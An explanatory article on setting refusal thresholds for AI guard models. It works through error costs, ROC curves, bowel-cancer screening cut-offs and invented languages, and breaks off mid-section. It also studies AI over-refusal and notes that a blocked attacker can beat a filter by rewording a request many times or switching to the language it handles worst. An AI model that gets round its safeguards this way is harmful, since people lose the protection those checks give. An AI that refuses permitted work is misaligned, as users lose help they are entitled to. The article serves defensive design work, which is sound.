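# Setting refusal thresholds when error costs differ across user populations

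## What does a refusal threshold decide?

A refusal threshold is the score at or above which an AI safety filter refuses a request. Companies that run large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, want the models to refuse requests that could help someone do serious harm and to answer the rest. No filter separates the two perfectly, so a lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also turns away more people with innocent questions. Doctors face much the same choice when they decide how high a blood reading must be before they call a patient back for further tests, and almost the same mathematics applies.

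### Where a refusal comes from

A user's request can be refused at two points. One is the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. The model produces a refusal as text, like any other response, with no risk score that the operator could compare with a threshold.

The other point is a guard model, a separate classifier that scores requests or answers for harm and can block them. In the simplest version, described in *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025), the guard estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe, and the system withholds the answer if that probability is at or above a threshold τ. An operator can change τ quickly. In *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a study of a safety detector for models that take images as well as text, raising the threshold reduced false refusals but let more unsafe requests through, without retraining the model or the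 detector.

Anthropic offers one model with two levels of safeguards. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable is available to the public and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted people and organisations can get Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic also runs classifiers on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one with text they didn't type. The system often sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called a fallback. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also described how they screen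 live traffic, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips that surveys the practice.

Operators can partly control trained refusal through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave each of 13 models the same test requests under eight families of system prompt, to find out whether the prompts made models better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones or just made them refuse more readily. The prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, while their ability to tell the requests apart changed less, and in different directions for different models. A system prompt therefore shifts something like a threshold,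 but the operator cannot set that threshold to a chosen value and can find out where it is only by testing.

With both layers in place, a harmful request has to get past both, and either can block a harmless one. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, 1% should get through. But the experiments in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggest that the misses often overlap, which would let more through. On one set of test requests, the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged requests that the main model refused at 6.4 times the rate of those the main model answered. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard, the ratio was only 1.1. A provider therefore has to test the layers together to know how many harmful requests get through.

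### The two errors

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but should not help anyone synthesise Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A false refusal occurs when the filter refuses the student's homework request, and leakage occurs when it lets through a request for a nerve agent recipe and the model answers.

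The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. The leakage rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers. In medical screening, these are called the false-positive and false-negative rates. Their denominators usually differ by a lot. With 99,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, a 2% rate for each means 1,980 false refusals and 20 leaks.

### A worked example: Language A

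Suppose a guard model scores requests from speakers of Language A, an invented population. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3. Scores for each kind are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The prevalence, or share of requests that are harmful, is 1%. The provider refuses every request that scores 2 or more.

A harmless request has to land two standard deviations above its average before the filter refuses it, and 2.3% do. A harmful request escapes if it lands more than one standard deviation below its own average, and 15.9% do. Out of 100,000 requests, that gives:

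| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2,252 | 96,748 | 99,000 |
| Harmful | 841 | 159 | 1,000 |
| All | 3,093 | 96,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 3,093 refusals, 841 (about 27%) are correct. The other 73% are refusals of harmless requests, even though the filter refuses only one harmless request in 44.

Prevalence is the reason. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a thin slice of them outweighs a thick slice of the harmful ones. With prevalence p, false refusal rate f and leakage rate m, the share of refusals that are correct is

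p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value. With the same filter and threshold, it rises to 80% when the prevalence p is 10% and falls to 3.6% when p is 0.1%.

Good figures for the prevalence of unsafe prompts are scarce. For *TWGuard*, a study of a guard model for Taiwan, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) assembled 18,134 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe, a share they consider close to the natural rate. But a language model wrote about half of the unsafe prompts, and most of the others came from a discussion board. Their data also included 21,012 distinct prompts from real conversations with an assistant. An automatic screen picked 930 of these for human annotators, who found 48 unsafe ones. That is about 0.2% of the 21,012, or more if the screen missed some. With Language A's filter and threshold, 74% of refusals would be correct at the 7.18%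 rate and about 8% at the lower rate.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | False refusal rate | Leakage rate | False refusals per 100,000 requests | Leaks per 100,000 requests | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15,707 | 23 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6,614 | 67 | 12% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2,252 | 159 | 27% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 615 | 309 | 53% |
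| 3.0 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 134 | 500 | 79% |

The pair of error rates in each row is an operating point, and a filter's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve connects all the operating points it can reach. The vertical axis shows the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, which is 1 minus the leakage rate, and the horizontal axis shows the false refusal rate. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on this curve, and the best choice depends on how much worse a leak is than a false refusal. The provider needs a better filter to reduce both error rates at once.

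The usual summary of the whole curve is the area under it, or AUC. It equals the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In Language A, the harmful request's score minus the harmless one's is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(3/√2), or 0.983, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A filter can therefore rank 98% of such pairs correctly and still be wrong in most of its refusals.

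A gap of 3 is realistic. Gupta and Tanwisuth estimated the same quantity from the refusals of the models they tested. Using 850 requests, they got 3.02 for Google's Gemma-4-31B. They got 3.14 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but used only about 30 requests for each because of cost. The weakest model scored 0.98. All of these figures assume bell curves of equal width, because a trained model has no threshold that researchers can vary.

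Real scores can be much harder to set a threshold on than Language A's. Two filters that perform equally well at their default settings may perform very differently once a provider limits how many safe requests they can flag. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares an English-language guard model, Iris, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to classify requests. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are right, were 88.8% and 88.5%. But when each model could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Language A's filter would catch 91%. Scores from reasoning models such as DeepSeek tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging safe requests also misses many harmful ones.

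### What counts as harmful

All these rates depend on someone first sorting requests into harmful and harmless, and people sort them differently. When Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check publicly available safety benchmarks against the Iris policy, both models rejected the original label on about 16% of items. Chu and colleagues note that a prompt about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore, even though people speak Mandarin in both.

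Even a few labelling mistakes can greatly inflate the measured leakage rate. If annotators in Language A wrongly mark one in 200 harmless requests as harmful, regardless of score, they add 495 harmless requests to the 1,000 harmful ones. The filter correctly lets nearly all of those 495 through, but they count as leakage, so the measured rate rises from 15.9% to 43%.

More careful annotation would not resolve requests that have both good and bad uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and fallbacks to a weaker model on biology queries fell by about 85% in its tests. It still deliberately sends requests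 in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. It therefore does not count it as an error when a vaccine researcher gets the weaker model, even if the researcher considers it one.

In practice, "harmful" tends to mean "harmful under the provider's policy". That definition makes both errors measurable, but a low false refusal rate is no evidence that the policy prohibits the right requests.

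There is a similar looseness about what counts as a refusal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a test of about 1,100 prompts that look dangerous but that a model can answer safely. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of that time, complied with 87.5% of them. When the team also gave credit for safe partial answers, the figure rose to 99.7%. Its false refusal rate on these prompts was 12% or 0.3%, depending on what one thinks of half an answer. (Neither is a rate for ordinary use, since the team picked prompts that provoke refusals.)

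### Whose requests the rates describe

An error rate applies to a particular group of users, and the same threshold can produce a different rate for another group, even when both send ordinary chats. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, thresholds that flagged 1% of the conversations in one public collection, WildChat, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of those in another, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

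Researchers have compared user populations most directly by language and dialect. Developers train most guard models mainly on English. Chu and colleagues traced many of the errors that existing guards make in Taiwan to local political terms, internet slang and sentences that mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. Even a guard that officially supports Chinese can make these errors.

A user's profession affects how often they are wrongly refused, because experts ask innocent questions that sound alarming. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version of Anthropic's system, reports a false refusal rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers did better on such questions, which suggests that a limited grasp of chemistry contributed to the false refusals.

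A user's age can change whether a request counts as harmful. A provider might reasonably treat a request for betting tips as harmless from an adult and harmful from a fourteen-year-old, so a model that answers both is right to answer the adult but wrongly fails to refuse the fourteen-year-old.

An average over populations hides most of this, because the largest group dominates it. Anthropic reports that a later version of its system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. Suppose that one harmless request in a thousand came from a working chemist who met the earlier version's 26% refusal rate, and that everyone else met the 0.05% rate. The overall rate would still be only 0.076%, but the chemists would receive about a third of all the false refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran Claude Fable 5, the share of prompts that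 fell back to a weaker model varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

Another weakness of average leakage rates is that they weight each population by its traffic. A person intent on misuse who speaks two languages, or can use a translator, can write in whichever language the filter handles worst, however little traffic that language gets.

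## How do the costs of the two errors fix the threshold?

Suppose a provider decides that one leak is as bad as 100 false refusals. Its cost ratio is then 100, and if the filter's scores are calibrated, that ratio is all the provider needs to set the threshold. Calibrated scores match the actual frequency of harmful requests, so about 5% of the requests that the filter scores at 5% are harmful.

### The rule for a single request

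Take one request with probability q of being harmful. Refusing it is a mistake only if it is harmless, which has probability 1 − q, and the mistake costs C_F. Answering it is a mistake only if it is harmful, and that mistake costs C_L. The provider should refuse when the expected cost of refusing is no higher than the expected cost of answering:

(1 − q)C_F ≤ qC_L

Collecting the terms in q gives

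q ≥ C_F / (C_F + C_L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a leak is k times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). A ratio of 100 gives a threshold of 1/101, or just under 1%, and a ratio of 20 gives 1/21, or about 4.8%.

At a ratio of 100, refusing requests that are 98% likely to be innocent does less harm than answering them, though a threshold this low can look unreasonable. Out of 100 such requests, two are harmful. Answering all 100 does as much harm as 200 false refusals, while refusing them all results in only 98.

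Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into clinical medicine, most famously in a 1980 paper on decision thresholds. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill should treat once the probability of illness reaches H/(H + B), where H is the harm of treating a healthy person and B is the benefit of treating an ill one. (They also considered a doctor who can order a test first, and a provider likewise has options between answering and refusing.) *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. This means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 20% is 1/(1 + 4).

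### The same rule on the ROC curve

Often a provider has only raw scores and the error rates it measured on test requests. It can still apply the rule by using the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful requests caught against the false refusal rate. With prevalence π, false refusal rate f and leakage rate m, the average cost per request is

(1 − π)fC_F + πmC_L

Lowering the threshold a little adds Δf to the false refusal rate and takes Δm off the leakage rate. This is worth doing as long as πC_LΔm is larger than (1 − π)C_FΔf. The provider should stop when the two are equal, at which point

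Δm/Δf = ((1 − π)/π)(C_F/C_L)

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve, because each harmful request that stops leaking is one more that the filter catches. The curve is steep at high thresholds and flattens as the threshold falls, so the provider keeps lowering the threshold until the slope equals the right-hand side. With Language A's prevalence of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.99 for a cost ratio of 100 and 4.95 for a ratio of 20.

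Prevalence appears in this version because a ROC curve contains no information about it. Each axis is a rate within one kind of request, so doubling the number of harmful requests in the test set leaves the curve where it was, apart from sampling error. A calibrated probability already takes prevalence into account. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

q/(1 − q) = (π/(1 − π)) × slope

The slope at a given score is how many times as common that score is among harmful requests as among harmless ones. Substituting this expression for q into the first version of the rule gives the second.

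The distinction matters when prevalence changes. Suppose Language A's prevalence falls to 0.1% while the cost ratio stays at 100. The provider should still refuse at a probability of 0.99%, but that probability now corresponds to a raw score of 2.27 instead of 1.50. A provider that leaves its raw threshold at 1.50 will refuse 6.7% of harmless requests when it should refuse 1.2%.

### Language A at different cost ratios

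In Language A, a score of s is e^(3s − 4.5) times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. Setting this equal to 99/k and solving for s gives the threshold

s = 1.5 + ln(99/k)/3

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a range of cost ratios:

| Cost ratio | Refuse at this probability of harm | Score threshold | False refusal rate | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.03 | 2.1% | 16.7% |
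| 100 | 0.99% | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.73 | 23.3% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −0.04 | 51.5% | 0.1% |

Out of 100,000 requests, a provider that considers letting a harmful request through 20 times as bad as a false refusal makes about 2,080 false refusals and lets 167 harmful requests through. A provider that considers it 100 times as bad makes about 6,660 false refusals and lets 66 through. The stricter provider refuses about 4,580 more harmless requests to stop 100 more harmful ones, or 46 for each, which is worthwhile at a ratio of 100 but not at a ratio of 20.

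The bottom row helps explain why Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology queries to Claude Fable 5. At a cost ratio that high, even a fairly good filter has to refuse a large share of harmless requests.

### Rules that leave the costs out

Many people choose thresholds without mentioning costs. One popular method is to maximise Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950. The index is the share of harmful requests caught minus the false refusal rate, and it peaks where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. By the slope condition, that point is optimal only if the cost ratio equals (1 − π)/π.

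For Language A, (1 − π)/π is 99, so Youden's index and a cost ratio of 100 lead to practically the same threshold, but only because the prevalence is 1%. At other prevalences, Youden's index would still put the threshold at 1.50, but the implied cost ratio would be 9 at a prevalence of 10% and 999 at 0.1%. Anyone who uses the index is therefore assuming that each harmful request is worse when such requests are rarer, which is an odd assumption for nerve agents or fraud. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a heart-disease study from October 2026, reports results at a Youden threshold and at risk thresholds from 5% to 30%, so that doctors can use the results for the threshold that matches their view of the costs.

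Another method is to fix a budget for false refusals and catch as many harmful requests as possible within it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this method for hypothesis tests. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) applies it to a filter that protects language models in road-traffic systems, minimising the share of attacks that get through subject to a limit on delay and a false-alarm budget that is typically 3%. In Language A, a 3% budget gives a threshold of 1.88 and a leakage rate of 13.2%. The implied cost ratio is 32, but it would be 319 if the prevalence were 0.1%.

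A provider can check a false-positive budget using only harmless requests, which are easy to collect, and without knowing how common harmful requests are. But a provider can stay within its budget and still catch almost no harmful requests. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested whether detectors could identify AI-written posts about disasters. Fourteen detector configurations had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. With thresholds set to keep false positives low, the best of them caught 3.6% of the AI-written posts.

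If a filter's scores carry no information, the cost rule leads a provider to answer every request or refuse every request, rather than use a 3% budget to refuse people at random. This is because every request has the same probability of harm, which is the prevalence. With Language A's 1% prevalence, a provider with a cost ratio of 20 should switch the filter off and answer everything, and a provider with a ratio of 1,000 should refuse everything.

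Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin put the costs back in with a measure called net benefit, which they proposed in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted to judge medical prediction models by their consequences, using only the data on which researchers had tested the models. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus a discounted number of false positives, divided by the total number of people n:

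TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Here p_t is the threshold probability. Since p_t is 1/(1 + k), the discount p_t/(1 − p_t) is 1/k, and maximising net benefit gives the same threshold as minimising cost. In Language A, with a cost ratio of 20, the filter catches 833 harmful requests per 100,000 requests and makes about 2,080 false refusals, which count as 104 after the 1/20 discount. The net benefit is 729, equivalent to catching 729 harmful requests with no false refusals. Answering every request has a net benefit of 0, and refusing every request has a net benefit of −3,950.

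A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, each corresponding to a different cost ratio. If one guard model has a higher net benefit than another at every ratio that anyone in the company would defend, the company can buy it before agreeing on a ratio.

### How bowel-cancer screening sets its cut-off

In bowel-cancer screening, people post a stool sample to a laboratory, which measures the blood in it with a faecal immunochemical test, or FIT. Anyone whose result reaches the cut-off is invited for a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A lower cut-off finds more cancers but also sends more healthy people for a colonoscopy.

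Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs*, studied 7,398 people in Germany who all had a colonoscopy, whatever their test result. They could therefore count missed cancers as well as false alarms. They applied the cut-offs of 30 countries, from 8.5 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool (µg/g) in Flanders to 120 µg/g in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Per 100,000 people screened, the Flemish cut-off would lead to 17,598 colonoscopies and find 687 of 700 cancers. The English one would lead to 2,636 colonoscopies and find 389.

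As the cut-off falls, each extra cancer takes more colonoscopies to find. In these data, lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 µg/g takes seven or eight extra colonoscopies for each extra cancer, while lowering it from 20 to 10 takes about 120. The figures are rough, because only 54 people in the study had cancer, and the figures leave out the precancerous growths that a colonoscopy also finds. But they reflect the slope of the ROC curve. A programme should keep lowering its cut-off until finding one more cancer would take more colonoscopies than it is willing to do.

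Many programmes have too few colonoscopies to use the threshold that the error costs would set. The Netherlands started with a cut-off of 15 µg/g and raised it to 47 after six months, because more people tested positive than expected and there were too few colonoscopy appointments, according to *Incidence of interval colorectal cancer*. England's cut-off of 120 came from an analysis of cost-effectiveness and capacity, as Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) explain in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*. England began lowering it to 80 in January 2026, and *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* gives March 2028 as the completion date.

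A shortage of appointments affects the cut-off by making false positives more harmful. A false positive gives a healthy person an unpleasant day and a small risk of injury, and when there are no appointments to spare, that person also takes another patient's place. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare warns in *Screening för tjock- och ändtarmscancer* (2025) that screening must not displace people who already have symptoms, and notes that doctors still diagnose most bowel cancers outside the programme.

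An AI filter can refuse a million harmless requests without creating a waiting list or shortage that would force the provider to notice how many it is refusing.

Another reason not to carry medical cost ratios over to AI is that an AI refusal is usually not followed by a second, more accurate check. Pålsson (2023), in *Den nationella screeningen för kolorektalcancer*, argues that missed cancers matter more than false alarms, partly because a person with a false positive has a colonoscopy and gets the right diagnosis, while nobody looks any further at a person with a false negative. A student whose chemistry homework looked dangerous to an AI system gets no help, and the system receives no signal that it made a mistake. A false alarm therefore does more harm relative to the benefit of asking for help.

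### Why Sweden has used two cut-offs

Sweden's screening programme sends women for a colonoscopy at 40 µg/g and men at 80. The Stockholm–Gotland region introduced these cut-offs in 2015, after an evaluation found that its earlier stool test missed a larger share of cancers in women than in men (Ribbing Wilén, Saraste and Blom, 2022, *Interval cancers in a population-based screening program for colorectal cancer*). The national programme, which began in 2021, adopted the same cut-offs.

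Women with bowel cancer tend to have less blood in their stool than men with the disease. In *Interval cancer after two rounds of a Swedish population-based screening program*, Ribbing Wilén and Blom (2023) found a median reading of 153 µg/g in women and 265 µg/g in men among people diagnosed with cancer within a year of the test. They think one reason is that women's cancers are more often in the upper part of the bowel, where cancers produced lower readings. With separate cut-offs for women and men, the test caught 68% of cancers in women and 64% in men over two rounds of screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

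Ribbing Wilén, Saraste and Blom also estimated that a cut-off of 80 for everyone in the first round would have led to 844 fewer colonoscopies among women and 29 fewer cancers found. Sweden's lower cut-off for women therefore led to 29 extra colonoscopies for each extra cancer found, and 28 of those 29 found no cancer. Leaving aside the benefit of finding precancerous growths, the lower cut-off is justified only if a missed cancer is at least 28 times as bad as an unnecessary colonoscopy.

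The cost rule alone does not obviously lead to different cut-offs for women and men. If both errors cost the same for women as for men, the rule requires the same probability of cancer at the cut-off for both, though this may not catch the same share of cancers in each group. The first-round figures imply that colonoscopies found cancer in 8.5% of women and 8.6% of men with readings of 80 µg/g or above, so a high reading seems to mean about the same risk for both sexes. Among women between 40 and 79 µg/g, the share was 3.4%. The programme did not examine men in that range, so their figure is unknown, but it may well be similar.

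*Gender Differences in Fecal Immunochemical Test Performance for Early Detection* (Kapidzic, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2015) recommended a single cut-off for women and men because the share of positive results that were correct did not differ significantly between them at 10 µg/g.

The Swedish policy makes sense if the harm of a missed cancer, relative to that of a colonoscopy, is greater for women than for men, or if Sweden values equal detection for its own sake. *Benefits of colorectal cancer screening using fecal immunochemical testing* describes the aim in both Sweden and Finland as equity in the benefits of screening. A company considering separate thresholds for different languages would need to say which reason it has, because a cost estimate can be wrong in ways that a commitment to equality cannot.

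### What makes the costs differ

*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and doctors can have different thresholds for the same treatment. The costs of the two errors can differ at least as much between users of an AI system.

C_L is the harm that a refusal would have prevented. It depends first on how bad the harm is and how likely the answer is to lead to it. A working recipe for a pathogen could kill thousands of people, while a convincing scam email might cost one person their savings. Most answers to harmful requests probably lead to no harm, because the user was only curious or lacked the skill to act on them, so the average harm from a leak is far below the worst case.

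Who gets hurt also matters. Someone who asks for a dangerous crash diet mainly endangers themselves, and many people would let an adult take that risk, but someone who asks for a weapon endangers strangers who haven't consented. For some harms, the victims are likely to share the attacker's language. For example, a scam script in Language A threatens speakers of Language A, who are also the people who benefit when the filter refuses less. A nerve agent is equally deadly whatever language the instructions are in, so the harm from leaking them should hardly vary between languages.

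A refusal prevents nothing if the user can find the same text with a search engine, and it prevents little if a blocked attacker can reword the request until it gets through. If each rewording in Language A gets a fresh, independent score, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once at the threshold for a cost ratio of 20, and a 50% chance at the threshold for a ratio of 100. After 50 attempts, the chances are over 99.9% and 97%. Real rewordings resemble each other, so these figures overstate the attacker's chances, but repeated attempts still make a strict threshold less effective. If a refused attacker will succeed anyway with probability r, refusing averts only a fraction 1 − r of the harm, and C_L shrinks accordingly. A provider can lower r by detecting repeated attempts and suspending the account, so that each refusal averts more harm.

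C_F depends on how much the user needed the answer. A nurse checking the toxic dose of a drug in the middle of the night loses more from a refusal than a reader of crime novels who asks the same question. The refusal can also harm other people, in this case the patient. Zhou and Zhan point out that a disaster victim may use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar. A filter that rejects AI-written posts could then suppress a real call for help.

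The other factor is what else the user can turn to. If a model refuses an English speaker's medical question, the speaker can try a search engine, another chatbot or a telephone helpline. A speaker of a language with few medical websites may have nothing comparable. Suppose two populations both have Language A's scores and prevalence, and a leak is equally bad in both, but a false refusal is five times as bad in one because its speakers have nowhere else to ask. If the cost ratio is 100 in the better-served population, it is 20 in the other. The cost-minimising threshold is then 1.50 for the better-served population and 2.03 for the other, so the population with fewer alternatives should get the more lenient threshold.

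A provider should not count the same fact twice. For example, verified biologists probably send a smaller share of malicious requests than the general public. This lowers q, the probability that a request is harmful, and a calibrated score for biologists already reflects the lower probability. Lowering the leak cost C_L for the same reason would make the filter too lenient. C_L should be lower for biologists only if a leak to a malicious biologist does less damage than a leak to another malicious user. It probably does more, because biologists are better able to use what they learn.

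The rule also assumes that the hundredth false refusal costs the same as the first, which is often untrue for an individual user. Someone who meets one refusal a month may ignore it, but a chemist who meets one in every four questions may stop using the tool and lose the other three answers as well. When the same people repeatedly meet false refusals, the provider should raise C_F for that population.

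### Can anyone measure these costs?

A common objection is that a formula based on these costs is useless because nobody knows them. Even some users of the method agree that the costs are unknown. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, states that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

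The usual reply is that a provider cannot avoid weighing the two errors against each other, because every threshold implies a cost ratio. A provider that runs Language A's filter at a threshold of 3.0 is acting as if a leak were only 1.1 times as bad as a false refusal. At 2.0 the ratio is 22, and at 1.0 it is 444. If the provider finds 1.1 absurd, it has reason to reconsider its threshold even before measuring anything.

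This reply is weak because the implied ratio depends on prevalence. With Language A's filter, a threshold of 2.0 implies a cost ratio of 3 if prevalence is 7.18%, the higher of Chu and colleagues' two figures for Taiwan, and 111 if it is about 0.2%, the lower figure. A company that does not know how many of its users' requests are harmful cannot work out from its threshold how much weight it gives one error relative to the other.

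The fact that a threshold implies a cost ratio is no evidence that the ratio is right. The Dutch screening programme changed its threshold in its first six months because it ran short of colonoscopies, not because it had decided that missed cancers mattered less. Similarly, a provider may have inherited its threshold from a default setting, or chosen it because complaints about refusals had become embarrassing.

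Medicine has a practical way to find a starting figure. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls the cost ratio an "exchange rate" and suggests asking about common medical practice. Doctors asked how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer can draw on long experience of both errors. Nobody has comparable experience of harmful answers that get past an AI system's refusals. A provider can still ask its staff, outside experts and users how many innocent people they would turn away to stop one harmful answer of a given kind, though the replies are likely to vary widely.

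A moderately wide range of possible cost ratios raises the total cost only a little. Suppose a provider knows only that the ratio for Language A is between 20 and 100. It could use a ratio of about 45, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which gives a threshold of 1.76, a false refusal rate of 3.9% and a leakage rate of 10.8%. If the true ratio is 20 or 100, the total cost is about 11% higher than with the best threshold for that ratio.

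The compromise works much less well when the range is wider. If the ratio could be anything from 100 to 10,000, as it might be for help with biological weapons, the middle value is 1,000. Using it makes the total cost 82% too high if the true ratio is 100, and more than twice what it should be if the true ratio is 10,000.

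## Why does one threshold produce different errors in different languages?

A filter's scores may run higher or lower in one language than in another, so the same score can correspond to a different chance of harm. A provider can correct this miscalibration by converting the scores into accurate probabilities. Harmful and harmless requests may also get more similar scores in one language than in another. Converting the scores can't fix that overlap, because they don't contain the information needed to tell the requests apart. Most languages in which a filter performs poorly seem to have both problems to some degree.

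### Language B

Suppose the guard model from the earlier example also scores requests in Language B, another invented population. Harmless requests there score 0.5 on average and harmful ones score 2. The standard deviation is still 1 and the prevalence still 1%. The provider keeps its threshold at 2.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmless requests | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score of harmful requests | 3 | 2 |
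| False refusal rate | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Leakage rate | 15.9% | 50% |
| False refusals per 100,000 requests | 2,252 | 6,614 |
| Leaks per 100,000 requests | 159 | 500 |
| Refusals that are correct | 27% | 7% |
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.856 |

Both errors are about three times as common in Language B. If the threshold were only too strict for B, there would be more false refusals but fewer leaks, so something else must also be wrong.

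Suppose the guard model had simply added half a point to every score in Language A. Both error rates at a threshold of 2 would then be 6.7%, and raising the threshold to 2.5 would restore A's original rates exactly. The AUC would still be 0.983, because adding the same amount to every score does not change their order.

In Language B, the averages are only 1.5 points apart instead of 3. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false refusals to 2.3%, the same as in A, but leakage rises to 69%. Lowering it to 1 cuts leakage to A's 15.9%, but the filter then refuses 31% of harmless requests. No threshold gives speakers of B both of A's error rates, and B's lower AUC reflects this.

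### What a score of 2 means

A score of 2 is 4.5 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones in Language A, and 3.1 times as common in Language B. If 1% of requests in each language are harmful, a request that scores 2 has a 4.3% chance of being harmful in A and a 3.0% chance in B. The threshold of 2 therefore implies a cost ratio of 22 in A, as before, and 32 in B, though the provider never decided to treat the two groups of users differently.

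Scores are calibrated within a population when they match how often that population's requests are harmful. Calibration over all users together is weaker, because scores that are too high in one language can cancel out scores that are too low in another. If most of the traffic is in one language, the overall figures will look good as long as the figures for that language do.

Suppose the provider uses data from Language A to work out how to convert scores into probabilities, then applies the same conversion to Language B. A score of 3 becomes a 48% chance of harm when the true figure in B is 12%. A score of 1 becomes 0.2% when the true figure is 0.7%. The converted probabilities are too extreme at both ends, which researchers call overconfidence.

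If the provider fits a separate conversion from raw score to probability for each language and refuses every request above one probability, the raw-score cut-off differs between the languages. For a cost ratio of k, the cut-off is 1.5 + ln(99/k)/3 in Language A, as before, and 1.25 + ln(99/k)/1.5 in Language B.

| Cost ratio | Refuse at this probability of harm | Raw threshold in A | Raw threshold in B | False refusal rate in B | Leakage rate in B |
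|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.03 | 2.32 | 3.5% | 62.4% |
| 47 | 2.1% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 10.6% | 40.0% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.50 | 1.24 | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.73 | −0.29 | 78.6% | 1.1% |

Language B needs a higher raw threshold than Language A when the cost ratio is below 47, and a lower one when it is above 47. A provider therefore can't decide whether to be more lenient in Language B until it has settled its cost ratio.

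The table also shows that recalibration does little about overlap. At a cost ratio of 22, it moves B's threshold from 2 to 2.25, which cuts false refusals from 6.7% to 4.0% but raises leakage from 50% to 60%. The total cost of B's errors falls by less than 3% and is still three times A's. Calibrating both languages does not equalise their error rates either, and mathematicians have proved that it usually cannot.

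### Measuring calibration and correcting it

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by their stated probability, then compare the average stated probability in each bin, p, with the actual frequency, f. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

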